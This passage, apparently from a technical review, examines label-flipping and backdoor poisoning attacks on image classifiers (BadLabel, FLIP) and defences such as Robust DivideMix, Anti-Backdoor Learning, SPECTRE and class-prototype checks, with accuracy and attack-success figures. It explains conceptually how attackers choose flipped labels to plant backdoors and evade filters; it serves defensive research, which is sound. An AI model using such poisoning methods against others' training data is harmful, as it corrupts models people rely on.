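Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures. Suppose 3,000 of the ship pictures are clear photographs, far from any class boundary, and 2,000 of these are labelled "frog". The effect is the same whether an attacker or a faulty labelling process caused the errors. The noise rate in the class is 40%, below the 50% tipping point, but 67% of the clear photographs are mislabelled. A classifier that follows the most common label will classify clear ships as frogs and recognise only the unusual ones.

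With uniform errors at the same rate, "ship" would still be by far the most common label in the clear region. But if the errors all use one false label, 1,501 of them (30% of the class and 3% of the whole dataset) are enough to make that label the most common there.

If every class had the same pattern, the overall noise rate would be 40% and the relative signal strength would be zero for 60% of the inputs. The part of the lower bound that does not shrink with more data would then be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percentage points. With uniform errors at the same 40% rate, this part is zero because the relative signal strength is about 0.56 for every input.

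### Two worlds that produce the same data

Relabelling 80% of the ships as frogs makes a dataset look like one in which "frog" means ship. The clear region has the same ambiguity when only 40% of the class is mislabelled. Either the 2,000 "frog" labels there are mistakes, or people call such pictures frogs and the 1,000 "ship" labels are the mistakes. An algorithm that receives only the pictures and labels must produce the same model in both cases. Its prediction for a clear picture can be right in at most one of them, so its error rates on the region in the two cases add up to at least 100%.

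With K possible worlds, one for each class the region might belong to, the average error on the region is at least (K − 1)/K, which is the factor in the first term of Zhu and colleagues' bound. They say that no classifier trained only on noisy data can overcome these limits without additional assumptions. Oyen and colleagues make the related point that label errors are not generally distinguishable from classes that really overlap.

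Nothing in the dataset can rule out the second world. It seems absurd because a person can see that the pictures show ships, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset. A defender can settle the matter by assuming that the most common label for each kind of picture is the true one, but here that gives the wrong answer, "frog". The small-loss assumption is similar, and also leads to "frog" if the network learns the larger group first.

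Other assumptions can lead a defender to the right explanation, though not all do. If mistakes depend only on the true class, clear and unusual ships must have the same error rate. The unusual ships in this example have no wrong labels, so a defender who knows that they are ships could rule out a 67% error rate in the clear region. But the assumption is false here, and he would wrongly conclude that the clear pictures are not ships. It would work better to assume that clear and unusual ships belong to the same class because they look alike, provided that the defender measures likeness with features that the wrong labels have not influenced.

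Trusted labels need fewer assumptions, but they must include pictures from the affected region. The 3,000 clear ships are 6% of CIFAR-10's training set, so a random sample of 50 pictures with trusted labels has a 95% chance of including at least one of these ships. If the wrong labels dominated a group of only 100 pictures, a sample of 50 would have a 90% chance of missing the group, and the defender would need about 1,500 trusted labels to have a 95% chance of including one of its pictures. A trusted label also only establishes the class of one picture, so the defender must still assume that the pictures around it belong to the same class.

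## Repairs that distrust labels learned too quickly

If two explanations fit a dataset's pictures and labels equally well, a defender needs an assumption from outside the data to choose between them. Under BadLabel, the victim model fits the flipped labels earlier than the correct ones, so a defender can assume that labels learned quickly are suspect. Robust DivideMix, the defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed along with the attack, adds this assumption to DivideMix.

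### How Robust DivideMix changes the loss

Robust DivideMix begins with a short warm-up of ordinary training. It then works as follows.

1. It perturbs each label in the direction that raises the loss.
2. It computes every example's loss again with the perturbed label and splits the data on these new losses, as DivideMix does on the ordinary ones.
3. Later in training, it accepts a split only if a Bayesian mixture model fitted to the losses converges quickly.

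The perturbation uses the same derivative of the cross-entropy loss as the attack, so the entry q_c for class c in the label vector becomes

q′_c = q_c + λ(−log p_c),

where λ sets the size of the step. The attacker took these probabilities from a network trained on correct labels, but the defender takes them from the victim model.

Suppose the attacker has labelled a clear photograph of a ship "frog". After the warm-up, the victim model gives "frog" a probability of 0.90, "ship" 0.08 and "truck" 0.02. The ordinary loss is 0.11, so standard DivideMix would treat the label as clean. With λ = 1, the entries of the perturbed label are 1.11 for "frog", 2.53 for "ship" and 3.91 for "truck".

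The losses plotted in *BadLabel* use hard labels, which name a single class, usually the one with the largest entry. Here that class is "truck", and the loss rises from 0.11 to 3.91.

Suppose the model gives a difficult but correctly labelled picture of a deer probabilities of 0.45 for "deer", 0.30 for "horse" and 0.25 for "dog". The perturbed entries are 1.80, 1.20 and 1.39. "Deer" still has the largest entry, and the loss stays at 0.80. The correct label now has a lower loss than the flipped label, which had the lower loss before the perturbation.

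In general, the perturbation replaces the assigned class y with a less probable class c when

p_y / p_c > e^(1/λ).

The threshold is about 2.7 for λ = 1, 3.5 for λ = 0.8 and 148 for λ = 0.2. A label that the model fits confidently is far more probable than the least probable class, so it is replaced first, and its replacement has a very high loss.

The order of the two pictures doesn't depend on the conversion to hard labels. If the perturbed label is kept as a list of numbers, the new loss is the old loss plus λ Σ_c (log p_c)². This extra term is about 21.7 for the ship and 4.0 for the deer, because confident predictions make some of the logarithms very large in magnitude.

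### What the perturbation throws away

The extra term does not depend on the assigned label, and it grows with the model's confidence. The hard-label version behaves similarly when λ is large. The table shows the loss of the ship photograph under each of its three possible labels, with the model's prediction held fixed.

| λ | Labelled "frog" (0.90) | Labelled "ship" (0.08) | Labelled "truck" (0.02) |
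|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 0.11 | 2.53 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 3.91 | 2.53 | 3.91 |
| 1 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

At λ = 1, all three labels end up as "truck", so the loss is the same whichever one the picture originally carried. With ten classes, λ = 1 replaces any label with a probability above about 0.23, because the nine other classes share the remaining probability and the label is therefore at least 2.7 times as probable as the weakest of them. For most pictures, the new loss then measures how low a probability the model gives its least likely class.

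The split therefore tends to separate pictures that are easy for the model from hard ones. This helps against BadLabel, which puts false labels on clear photographs and leaves the correct labels on difficult ones. The defence removes the labels from the clear photographs of ships, including the few correct labels, and trains on the unusual ones. DivideMix's semi-supervised step can then extend the label "ship" to the clear photographs because they resemble the unusual ones.

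This would explain how the method can work even when most labels on clear ships are false. Accuracy scores alone cannot confirm the explanation, though. Checking it would require counting the flipped and correct labels in each split.

When label errors are random, the same perturbation removes useful evidence about which labels are wrong. Suppose the model has learned to recognise dogs and gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 on two similar pictures, one labelled "dog" and one mislabelled "truck". The ordinary loss is low for the first and high for the second. With λ = 1 and the probabilities in the table, the perturbation would make their losses identical.

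### Checking whether a split is usable

Standard DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses and accepts whatever split results. Robust DivideMix treats fast convergence of a Bayesian mixture model as a sign that the losses divide the data cleanly. The model starts with a prior distribution over the weights, means and widths of the curves and updates it in rounds until a further round makes little difference. This usually takes only a few rounds if the losses form two distinct groups, but it takes longer if the groups overlap, because many different pairs of curves then fit almost equally well.

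The check tests for separation between the groups, but they can be well separated and still be in the wrong order, as with standard DivideMix. The check can help only after the perturbation has put the groups in the right order.

Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method and retrain, support this. With 40% BadLabel noise on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 86.70% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got 74.08% without the Bayesian mixture, 60.16% without the perturbation and 53.47% without the filtering of poor splits.

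Without the perturbation, the score is within two points of standard DivideMix's 58.44%, so the extra checking achieves little when the losses start out misleading. Removing the filter instead puts the method about five points below standard DivideMix. Perturbed losses can evidently produce worse splits than the original ones, so the repair depends on the filter to reject them.

### Results against BadLabel and other noise

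The next table gives the highest CIFAR-10 test accuracy reached in any epoch, in per cent. Each cell lists standard DivideMix first and Robust DivideMix second.

| Source of the wrong labels | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadLabel | 84.81 / 92.07 | 58.44 / 86.70 | 28.38 / 76.47 | 6.87 / 27.41 |
| Symmetric | 96.21 / 95.45 | 95.08 / 94.84 | 94.80 / 94.25 | 81.95 / 61.59 |
| Asymmetric | 94.82 / 91.77 | 94.20 / 86.88 | – | – |
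| Instance-dependent | 91.97 / 90.44 | 85.84 / 89.71 | 81.59 / 78.12 | 59.06 / 60.64 |

The gain against BadLabel is 28 points at 40% noise and 48 points at 60%. None of the eleven existing algorithms came near 76% accuracy at 60% noise. Most of the gain lasts to the end of training, with accuracy over the final epochs averaging 85.96% at 40% noise and 73.29% at 60%. Results vary more between runs than those of most older methods, with a standard deviation of nearly four points at both noise rates.

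Other defences beat Robust DivideMix in some BadLabel tests. ProMix did about three points better on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise. On CIFAR-100, Robust DivideMix reached 65.29% at 20% noise and 46.64% at 40%, five and twelve points behind RoG. At 60% noise, it reached 41.80%, sixteen points ahead of RoG.

The repair lowers accuracy by less than one point under symmetric noise at rates up to 60%, but by seven points under 40% asymmetric noise and twenty under 80% symmetric noise. Averaged over the four kinds of noise at a rate of 40%, Robust DivideMix still leads standard DivideMix by 89.53% to 83.39%. That lead comes entirely from one of the four, the attack that Robust DivideMix was designed for. Averaged over the other three, standard DivideMix is ahead by about one point.

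### The setting that has to match the attack

These scores also depend on knowledge that a real defender would lack, because Zhang and colleagues chose λ separately for each noise type and rate. They note the need to tune λ as a caveat.

Accuracy depends heavily on the step size λ. With 60% BadLabel noise, lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.8 reduces accuracy from 76.47% to 50.52%. Under symmetric noise, however, setting λ to 1.0 reduces accuracy from 86.53% to 70.10%, so a defender who prepared for BadLabel but encountered random errors would lose about 16 points.

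The formula suggests why no single value of λ works in both cases. When λ is small, the perturbation replaces hardly any labels, and the method relies on the ordinary small-loss assumption. When λ is large, confident predictions count against an example whatever its label. λ therefore sets how far the defender trusts a label that the model fits well, and the right setting depends on who or what produced the errors.

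A defender could use a small set of trusted labels to choose between the candidate values. With 100 trusted test pictures, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most about five percentage points, so the difference between 50% and 76% would usually be visible. The defender would have to train a model for each value and be confident that the trusted pictures came from the same source as the data the model will be used on.

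Robust DivideMix was also not attacked directly in these experiments, so the results only show how the repair performs against an attacker who does not know about it. A defence-aware attacker might flip labels on difficult pictures, where the model's predictions stay uncertain and the perturbed loss stays low. Each flip could do less damage, but the defence would add to it by removing correct labels from the clear pictures. The attacker could also mix BadLabel's flips with random ones, so that every λ is wrong for part of the data. Koh and colleagues found that an attack on linear classifiers did far more damage when it was designed to get past a loss filter, which is a good reason to test defence-aware attacks on neural networks too.

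### Low loss as a sign of a backdoor

Backdoor researchers came to a similar suspicion two years before BadLabel. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks. Unlike label flipping, these attacks could add a trigger to the training pictures, such as a small pattern in a corner. Under all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. Under six of them, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger is a simple feature that always goes with the same label, so the network needs to learn little else to fit the poisoned examples.

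Deleting every low-loss example would be a poor defence. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss even when the average loss of the poisoned examples is low, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. After enough training, many clean examples have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore hold back the learning of the clean examples and use the few most suspicious examples to undo the backdoor.

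For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the training loss for each example is

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

While the loss ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61, so the model stays moderately confident on clean examples. The loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that many of them end up below 0.5 anyway. In experiments without the sign change, the losses of clean and poisoned examples overlapped, and the poison could no longer be isolated precisely.

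At the end of epoch 20, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest losses. For the remaining 80 epochs, it trains the network to lower the loss on the other 99% and raise it on the isolated 1%. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, so if 5,000 are poisoned, at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the ordinary training data. The method can still work because these images share a trigger and a target class with the isolated ones. Training the network not to associate the trigger with that class on a few hundred images weakens the association on all of them.

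Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. That rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the model puts in the attacker's class. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 84.76%, slightly above the 83.55% without a defence. On completely clean data, the method lowered accuracy by less than one point, from 89.12% to 88.41%, so wrongly suspecting an attack does little harm here.

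Li and colleagues argue that fast learning is a fundamental weakness of backdoors, because an attack that the network learns slowly would be less effective or would need more poisoned data. Their results support this only in part, since two of the three slower attacks still had success rates above 99% without a defence. The method reduced both rates to below 0.1%, so slowing an attack somewhat does not necessarily let it evade the method. It did worse when 70% of the data was poisoned, with success rates for two of the four attacks tested remaining above 60%.

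BadLabel would be harder for this method to repair because its flips have no common trigger and do not all point to one class. Raising the loss on 500 of 20,000 flipped labels might undo a few clusters and leave the others unchanged, so the defender would have to find most of the flips.

### Wrong labels that look right

Fast learning can also expose ordinary labelling mistakes. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied the wrong labels that a network learns first. They counted a label as learned once the network had predicted it in two consecutive epochs. Using a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, they sorted the 20,000 wrong labels by learning time into five groups of 4,000. They then trained new networks on the 30,000 correctly labelled pictures plus one group at a time. The noise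 rate was about 12% every time, but the group learned earliest reduced test accuracy most.

The network learns these wrong labels quickly because the pictures resemble their assigned class, as when an aeroplane against a large expanse of sea is labelled "ship". In a test with 20% noise, 53.8% of the wrong labels learned early belonged to pictures that the network, early in training, placed closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of the true one, compared with 5.4% of other wrong labels. The network also learns BadLabel's flips quickly, but it does so because many similar pictures carry the same implausible label.

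Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Early Cutting, starts from the usual assumption that labels learned early are mostly correct. It selects those labels and then re-examines the earliest two thirds of them with the same network at a later stage, around the point where it begins to overfit. It removes an example if the later network meets three conditions:

- its loss on the assigned label is among the highest 10%;
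- its confidence in its own prediction is among the highest 20%;
- the loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the picture.

In the aeroplane's case, the early network predicts "ship" because of the water, which matches the label. The later network has learned more about aeroplanes and confidently predicts a different class. The third condition is meant to avoid removing pictures that are merely hard to classify. After a set number of rounds, the method trains a new network on the remaining examples.

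One comparison used 40% instance-dependent noise and trained each method on 60% of the data. Selecting examples by learning time alone gave 83.12% accuracy, and adding Early Cutting raised this to 84.31%. Early Cutting removed 300 more examples, 91.33% of which had wrong labels. The noise rate of the selected set fell only from 12.52% to 12.06%, which fits the finding that a few of these labels do unusual harm. In the main experiments, which refined the selection in several ways, the method reached 90.78% and Co-teaching 81.91%.

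Early Cutting rechecks examples that had a low loss early in training and treats a high loss later as evidence of a wrong label. This works only if the later network has unlearned the wrong labels it fitted early. Under BadLabel that may never happen, because the flipped labels can continue to outweigh the correct ones on similar pictures. If the network still predicts "frog", its prediction matches the wrong label and the mistake goes undetected. Yuan and colleagues mention adversarially crafted labels as a known kind of hard noise, but their main experiments use synthetic random and instance-dependent errors, human errors and labels from the web. They also warn that in unbalanced data the method may remove correct labels from rare classes, the same groups that Co-teaching discarded in the medical tests.

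### What a low loss is evidence of

Co-teaching would keep the examples that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates as suspected poison. Both decisions can be sensible. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the labels is false, and that a share a of the false labels and a share b of the correct ones have a loss below some threshold. The probability that a label below the threshold is false is

ρa / (ρa + (1 − ρ)b).

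When label errors are random, a network early in training might have low loss on 5% of the false labels and 60% of the true ones. At a noise rate of 20%, only about 2% of the low-loss labels are then false, so keeping them works well. Suppose instead that the network learns the false labels first and has low loss on 90% of them, but still on 60% of the true ones. Then 27% of the low-loss labels are false at the same noise rate, and 50% are false at a noise rate of 40%.

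Even in the second case, discarding every low-loss label at 20% noise would remove nearly three correct labels for each false one. A stricter threshold can remove more bad examples than good ones. If a backdoor attack poisons 10% of the data, for example, the 1% of examples with the lowest loss might include 9% of the poisoned examples and 0.1% of the clean ones, so about 91% of that group would be poisoned.

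These shares are invented, and a defender could measure the real ones only by knowing which labels were false. Without trusted labels, he has to assume the shares, and therefore a particular source of error or a particular attack. Depending on that assumption, he may treat a low loss as a sign of a correct label or of a poisoned one.

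## A backdoor made only of flipped labels

The backdoors that Anti-Backdoor Learning can undo come from training pictures that contain the trigger. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor without the trigger ever appearing in the victim's training data, and showed that changing 2% or 3% of the labels is enough. The only evidence of the attack is in the labels, and the defender has to decide what to compare them with.

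BadLabel lowers overall accuracy, whereas a backdoored model should stay accurate on ordinary pictures so that nobody suspects it. The attack success rate here covers only test pictures from a single source class, which the trigger should make the model classify as the attacker's target class.

### How labels alone can plant a backdoor

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker might add a faint pattern of waves to pictures of trucks and label them "deer", so that the network learns to associate the waves with deer. An attacker who controls only the labels cannot add the waves, but he can find out how training on such pictures would change a network, and then look for labels that change it in the same way.

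The attacker first trains a model, called the expert, with an ordinary backdoor and records its parameters during training. He then searches for labels for the untouched pictures, so that a training step on them moves the parameters to nearly the same place as the matching step on the pictures with waves. If the match were perfect at every step, the victim's model would follow the expert's path and end up with the same backdoor. In practice the match is rough, and the search produces a list of probabilities for each picture instead of a single class. The attacker therefore flips the labels of the pictures for which a false class has the largest lead over the correct one.

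The attacker in Koh and colleagues' work also chose a target model before choosing the poison. FLIP applies the same idea to the path a model takes during training, without needing control over the inputs.

Jha and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the source class and deer as the target. The victim model, a small ResNet-32 network, had 92.38% accuracy when trained on correct labels. The attack success rate was 54.9% with 300 flipped labels, 87.2% with 500, and 99.4% with 1,000, which is 2% of the labels. Accuracy with 1,000 flips was still 90.68%.

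The choice of pictures matters a great deal. When the attacker relabelled 1,500 random trucks as deer, the success rate was 23.0%. Relabelling 5,000 raised it to 94.9%, but 5,000 is every truck in the training set, and accuracy fell to 82.97%, about what one would expect from a model that calls all trucks deer, with or without the waves. Choosing the 1,500 trucks whose pixels best matched the waves worked only slightly better than choosing at random, with a success rate of 32.0%. The pictures that FLIP selects must have some other connection with the trigger, which Jha and colleagues do not explain.

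FLIP reached only 29.9% success with a trigger of three altered pixels, and 21.8% when the attacker saw a fifth of the training pictures. Labels chosen with a ResNet-32 expert reached 98.0% on a larger ResNet-18, but 40.2% on a pretrained vision transformer, a different kind of image network, when the victim retrained only its last layer. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call FLIP highly sensitive to the victim's architecture. Across six datasets, they found that exceeding 50% success often reduced accuracy by more than eight points.

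In knowledge distillation, a student model learns from labels that a teacher model outputs for clean pictures. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher did not pass to the student in Jha and colleagues' test, where the attack success rate was 0.2%. When the attacker instead adjusted the teacher's outputs by the same method as FLIP, the rate was 98.7%, and the student's accuracy was 92.97%.

### One check in four feature spaces

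Most defences against backdoors look for poisoned examples in the internal representations of a model trained on the poisoned data. That model has fitted the labels the defender wants to check. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, asked whether such defences struggle because of the test they apply or the features they apply it to.

The first experiment reproduced FLIP with 1,500 flips, or 3% of CIFAR-10's labels. With trucks as the source and deer as the target, the attack success rate averaged 99.7% over three runs, and accuracy averaged 89.47%, compared with 92.57% for a model trained on correct labels. On dogs and cats, one of three harder pairs also tested, the success rate was 94.7% with dogs as the source. A model trained on correct labels already mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats and 0.1% of triggered trucks for deer, so even a perfect defence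 could not be expected to reduce the rates to zero.

The defender in these experiments has the images and their assigned labels, but no trusted labels and no knowledge of the trigger or the classes involved. The defender ranks the examples by how suspicious their labels look, deletes the most suspicious ones and trains a new model on the rest.

One check counts how many of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours carry a different label. Paudice and colleagues used a similar vote to relabel examples, but here the count only ranks them. The other is the class-prototype check. It averages the features of all pictures with the same label and gives each picture the score

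max_c (f · μ_c) − f · μ_y,

where f is the picture's feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, y is the assigned label and the dot product measures similarity. Suppose that a truck has a similarity of 0.8 to the truck average and 0.3 to the deer average, and lower values for the other classes. It scores 0 with the label "truck" and 0.5 with the label "deer". Because flipped labels distort the averages, Dey and Islam recompute each one after dropping the 20% of the class furthest from it.

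Both checks used features from four networks. Two were ResNet-32s, one trained on the poisoned labels and the other on the correct ones. The other two were versions of DINOv2, a public image encoder trained on web pictures without labels. DINOv2's features are label-independent, meaning that the encoder never saw the labels under suspicion.

On dogs and cats, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, 0.967 with features from the smaller DINOv2, and 0.995 with features from the network trained on correct labels. AUROC is the probability that a check ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.546 is barely better than chance.

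The table also gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average share of flipped labels among the top-ranked examples as the defender works down the list. A random ranking would score about 0.03 here, and a perfect ranking would score 1. In each cell, the first number is for trucks and deer and the second is for dogs and cats.

| Source of the features | Neighbour check | Class-prototype check |
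|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The last row is a control rather than a defence, because anyone who could train a network on the correct labels would not need to look for false ones. The control is needed because DINOv2 differs from the poisoned ResNet-32 in size, design and training data, so its better score might have nothing to do with the flipped labels. The two ResNet-32s differ only in the labels they learned from, and the checks work far better on the one that learned from correct labels, so fitting the flipped labels must spoil the features. Likewise, BadLabel's flips should be distinguishable by their loss under a network trained on correct labels, but not under one trained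 on the flips.

The two ResNet-32s are also extreme cases. After 200 epochs, a network has largely memorised its training labels, so the network trained on flipped labels groups a dog labelled "cat" with the cats, while the one trained on the true labels groups it with the dogs. Dey and Islam did not test the cases in between, such as a poisoned network at an early epoch or one trained on one part of the data and used to check the labels in another. Either might give a defender usable features without an outside encoder.

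### What the victim's loss still shows

Dey and Islam also tried the check that needs the least computation, which ranks examples by their loss under the trained victim model. The AUROC was 0.893 on trucks and deer and 0.757 on dogs and cats. Both are well above chance, so flipped labels still tended to have higher losses than correct ones. FLIP weakened the link between high loss and a false label, whereas BadLabel reversed it early in training.

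The dataset has 48,500 correct labels and only 1,500 flipped ones, so even an AUROC of 0.893 leaves thousands of correct labels ranked above a typical flipped one. On average, the fraction of correct labels ranked above a flipped label is 1 − AUROC, which is about 5,200 labels for trucks and deer and about 11,800 for dogs and cats.

To catch 90% of the flips, the loss filter deletes 14,382 correctly labelled pictures on trucks and deer, or 30% of all such pictures. On dogs and cats it deletes 29,393, or 61%. The class-prototype check on the smaller DINOv2's features catches the same share of flips but deletes 69 correctly labelled pictures on trucks and deer and 2,082 on dogs and cats.

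Ranking examples by the margin between the assigned class's score and the highest score among the other classes gave almost the same results as ranking by the loss. On dogs and cats, the loss reached an AUPRC of 0.102, better than the 0.049 from the neighbour check on the victim's own features. The loss still contains some information about which labels were hard to fit when almost none remains in the features.

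This experiment does not settle how Co-teaching or DivideMix would do, because those methods use the loss during training, while Dey and Islam used the loss after training. FLIP's flips might be easier to find at an earlier epoch. The available evidence on label-noise learning is indirect. Xu and colleagues tried DivideMix and four similar methods against a different label-only backdoor, and none was an effective defence.

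Treating low loss as the warning sign does not seem to work either. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Anti-Backdoor Learning left FLIP with a success rate of 99.0% and reduced accuracy to 50.0%. They also found that FLIP takes more than 20 epochs to succeed, while Anti-Backdoor Learning selects suspected examples at the end of epoch 20. That may be too early to catch an attack that the network learns slowly.

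### What SPECTRE removes

One existing defence, SPECTRE, does stop FLIP on trucks and deer, although it uses the poisoned model's features. It builds on an approach from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), in which the defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes the features of all examples with the same label. The defender then finds the direction in which these features vary most, removes the examples furthest out along it, and retrains. Poisoned examples can stretch a class in an unusual direction even when none of them looks odd on its own.

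SPECTRE first estimates the normal spread of the features with a method that outliers hardly affect. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) explains that this makes the trace of the poison stand out. SPECTRE then ranks examples by a score that *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) introduced. This score accounts for every direction with too much spread, because different outliers may lie in different directions.

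Jha and colleagues tested SPECTRE against 1,500 flipped labels and got an attack success rate of 1.7% with 91.47% accuracy. Two simpler methods of the same kind left success rates of 86.3% and 79.4%. Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE to practitioners, but their results do not show how many correctly labelled pictures it deletes. SPECTRE normally uses the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender does not know, to decide how many examples to remove. In the analysis in *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), it removes at most 1.5 times the poisoned fraction.

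Dey and Islam therefore set SPECTRE to delete a fixed 20% of every class and compared it with the class-prototype check on features from the smaller DINOv2. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Classes and defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.47 | 99.73 |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94 | 0.97 |
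| Truck to deer, class prototypes | 2,981 | 92.23 | 0.20 |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.33 | 94.67 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12 | 51.30 |
| Dog to cat, class prototypes | 2,728 | 91.88 | 24.30 |

On trucks and deer, both defences remove the backdoor, but SPECTRE deletes more than three times as many pictures. Most of the unnecessary deletions happen because the target class is unknown. Of the 1,500 flipped labels, 1,209 were "deer", but SPECTRE also has to delete a fifth of each of the other nine classes. It deletes 8,555 correctly labelled pictures to catch 90% of the flips.

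On dogs and cats, SPECTRE finds only 85% of the flips even when it deletes half of every class. When it is given "cat" as the target class, it finds 83% and deletes 1,739 correctly labelled pictures, roughly competitive with the class-prototype check. So SPECTRE ranks pictures within the right class much better than you would guess from how many correctly labelled pictures it deletes overall.

SPECTRE's success on trucks and deer also limits what we can conclude from comparing feature spaces. Label-independent features help checks that compare a picture with its assigned label, but SPECTRE and similar methods use the label only to group the pictures, then look for unusual structure inside each group. The poisoned model creates that structure as it learns the backdoor. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one, had an AUROC of 0.903 within the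 "cat" class on the poisoned model's features but only 0.122 on DINOv2 features. DINOv2 had learned nothing from the flips, so the two clusters in its features were almost equal in size and unrelated to the attack.

Running an outside encoder is fairly quick. One pass of the smaller DINOv2 over CIFAR-10 took about 8% as long as training the victim. Including the final retraining, the class-prototype defence took the time of 1.08 training runs, while SPECTRE took the time of 2.00 because it needs a poisoned model before it can start.

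### Better detection scores and worse models

A defender cares about the model he ends up with, though researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC. Dey and Islam also used several detectors to delete the same number of pictures and retrained the victim each time. One detector was Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors. It compares each label with the class probabilities predicted by a model that did not train on that example. All the detectors used DINOv2 features. These are the results for dogs and cats, with 2,728 pictures deleted.

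| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.72 | 56.9 |
| Neighbours, simple count | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.51 | 53.6 |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.57 | 67.3 |
| Class prototypes, untrimmed | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.74 | 23.0 |
| Class prototypes, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.04 | 25.7 |

The two prototype checks had the lowest AUROC but gave the safest models. Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC, but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. Its AUROC was also higher when cars were the source class and trucks the target (0.961 against 0.959), though its AUPRC was much lower.

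AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the deletions cover only the first 5.5% of it. Moving a flipped label from position 20,000 to position 6,000 raises the AUROC but doesn't improve the model, because the label still stays in the training set. The simple neighbour count also produces ties near the top, because with 20 neighbours it can take only 21 values. On trucks and deer, 396 pictures tied for the highest value, so their order in the file decided which came first.

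The flips that a check misses can still do a lot of damage. The simple neighbour count found 67.7% of the flips on dogs and cats, leaving about 485 in the training data. In Jha and colleagues' experiments on trucks, 300 well-chosen flips were enough for a success rate above 50%.

AUPRC was the better guide, since it separated the prototype checks from the rest. But it did not always rank similar checks correctly. Trimming the prototypes raised AUPRC from 0.673 to 0.727, yet attack success also rose, from 23.0% to 25.7%. Dey and Islam count this as another case where detection improved but the model got worse. The evidence is thin, because attack success with the trimmed check on this pair had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across training runs. Such variation is far too small to explain the gap of more than 40 points between Confident Learning and the prototype checks.

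### Where flips can hide

The class-prototype check removed the backdoor on trucks and deer but left about a quarter of it on dogs and cats. To see why, Dey and Islam looked at each dog's nearest neighbours in the DINOv2 features and found 265 dogs for which at least half of these neighbours were cats. If an attacker relabels one of these dogs as a cat, the false label agrees with most of the labels around it. No truck had this many deer among its neighbours, so the label "deer" on a truck always conflicted with most of the labels nearby.

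The count was 82 for cats that could pass as dogs and 72 for cars that could pass as trucks. After deletion and retraining, the attack success rate was between 24% and 25% on all three pairs with a count above zero, even though the largest count was more than three times the smallest. The count may therefore indicate whether the defence can remove a backdoor completely, but not how much of it will survive. Even this rests on only one of the 29 CIFAR-10 pairs with a count of zero. A defender also could not compute the count, because it requires correct labels.

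An attacker who knows the defence can look for flips that it will miss. Dey and Islam gave the attacker full knowledge of the defender's encoder and check, and restricted him to flips that the check would pass. When he planned around the class-prototype check on dogs and cats, that check found 1.4% of his flips, while the simple neighbour count found 58.5% of them. Against an attacker who did not know about the prototype check, it had been far better than the neighbour count.

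The comparison gives the neighbour count an advantage, since the attacker was trying to avoid only the prototype check. There is better evidence that the neighbour count is hard to evade. At the same permitted level of suspicion, an attacker could place 579 flips that passed the prototype check but only 5 that passed the neighbour count.

Switching to a check the attacker had not planned for did not help in the retrained models. When the attacker planned around the neighbour count, the attack's success rate was 13.8% if the defender used that check and 15.8% if the defender switched to prototypes. When the attacker planned around prototypes, the rate was 24.2% with prototypes and 22.2% with the neighbour count, a difference too small to establish with three runs. Yet the neighbour count caught 45.0% of the flips in that case, compared with 28.4% for the prototype check. Dey and Islam conclude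 that, past some point, catching more flips no longer makes the model safer.

But evasion made the attack far less successful. Even with no deletion, these restricted attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted one. On trucks and deer, even a mild restriction reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 1.7%. The attacker could choose which labels to flip but not which false labels to use, and he did not redesign the attack around the restriction, so a more capable attacker might evade the defence with a smaller drop in success.

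### How far the comparison extends

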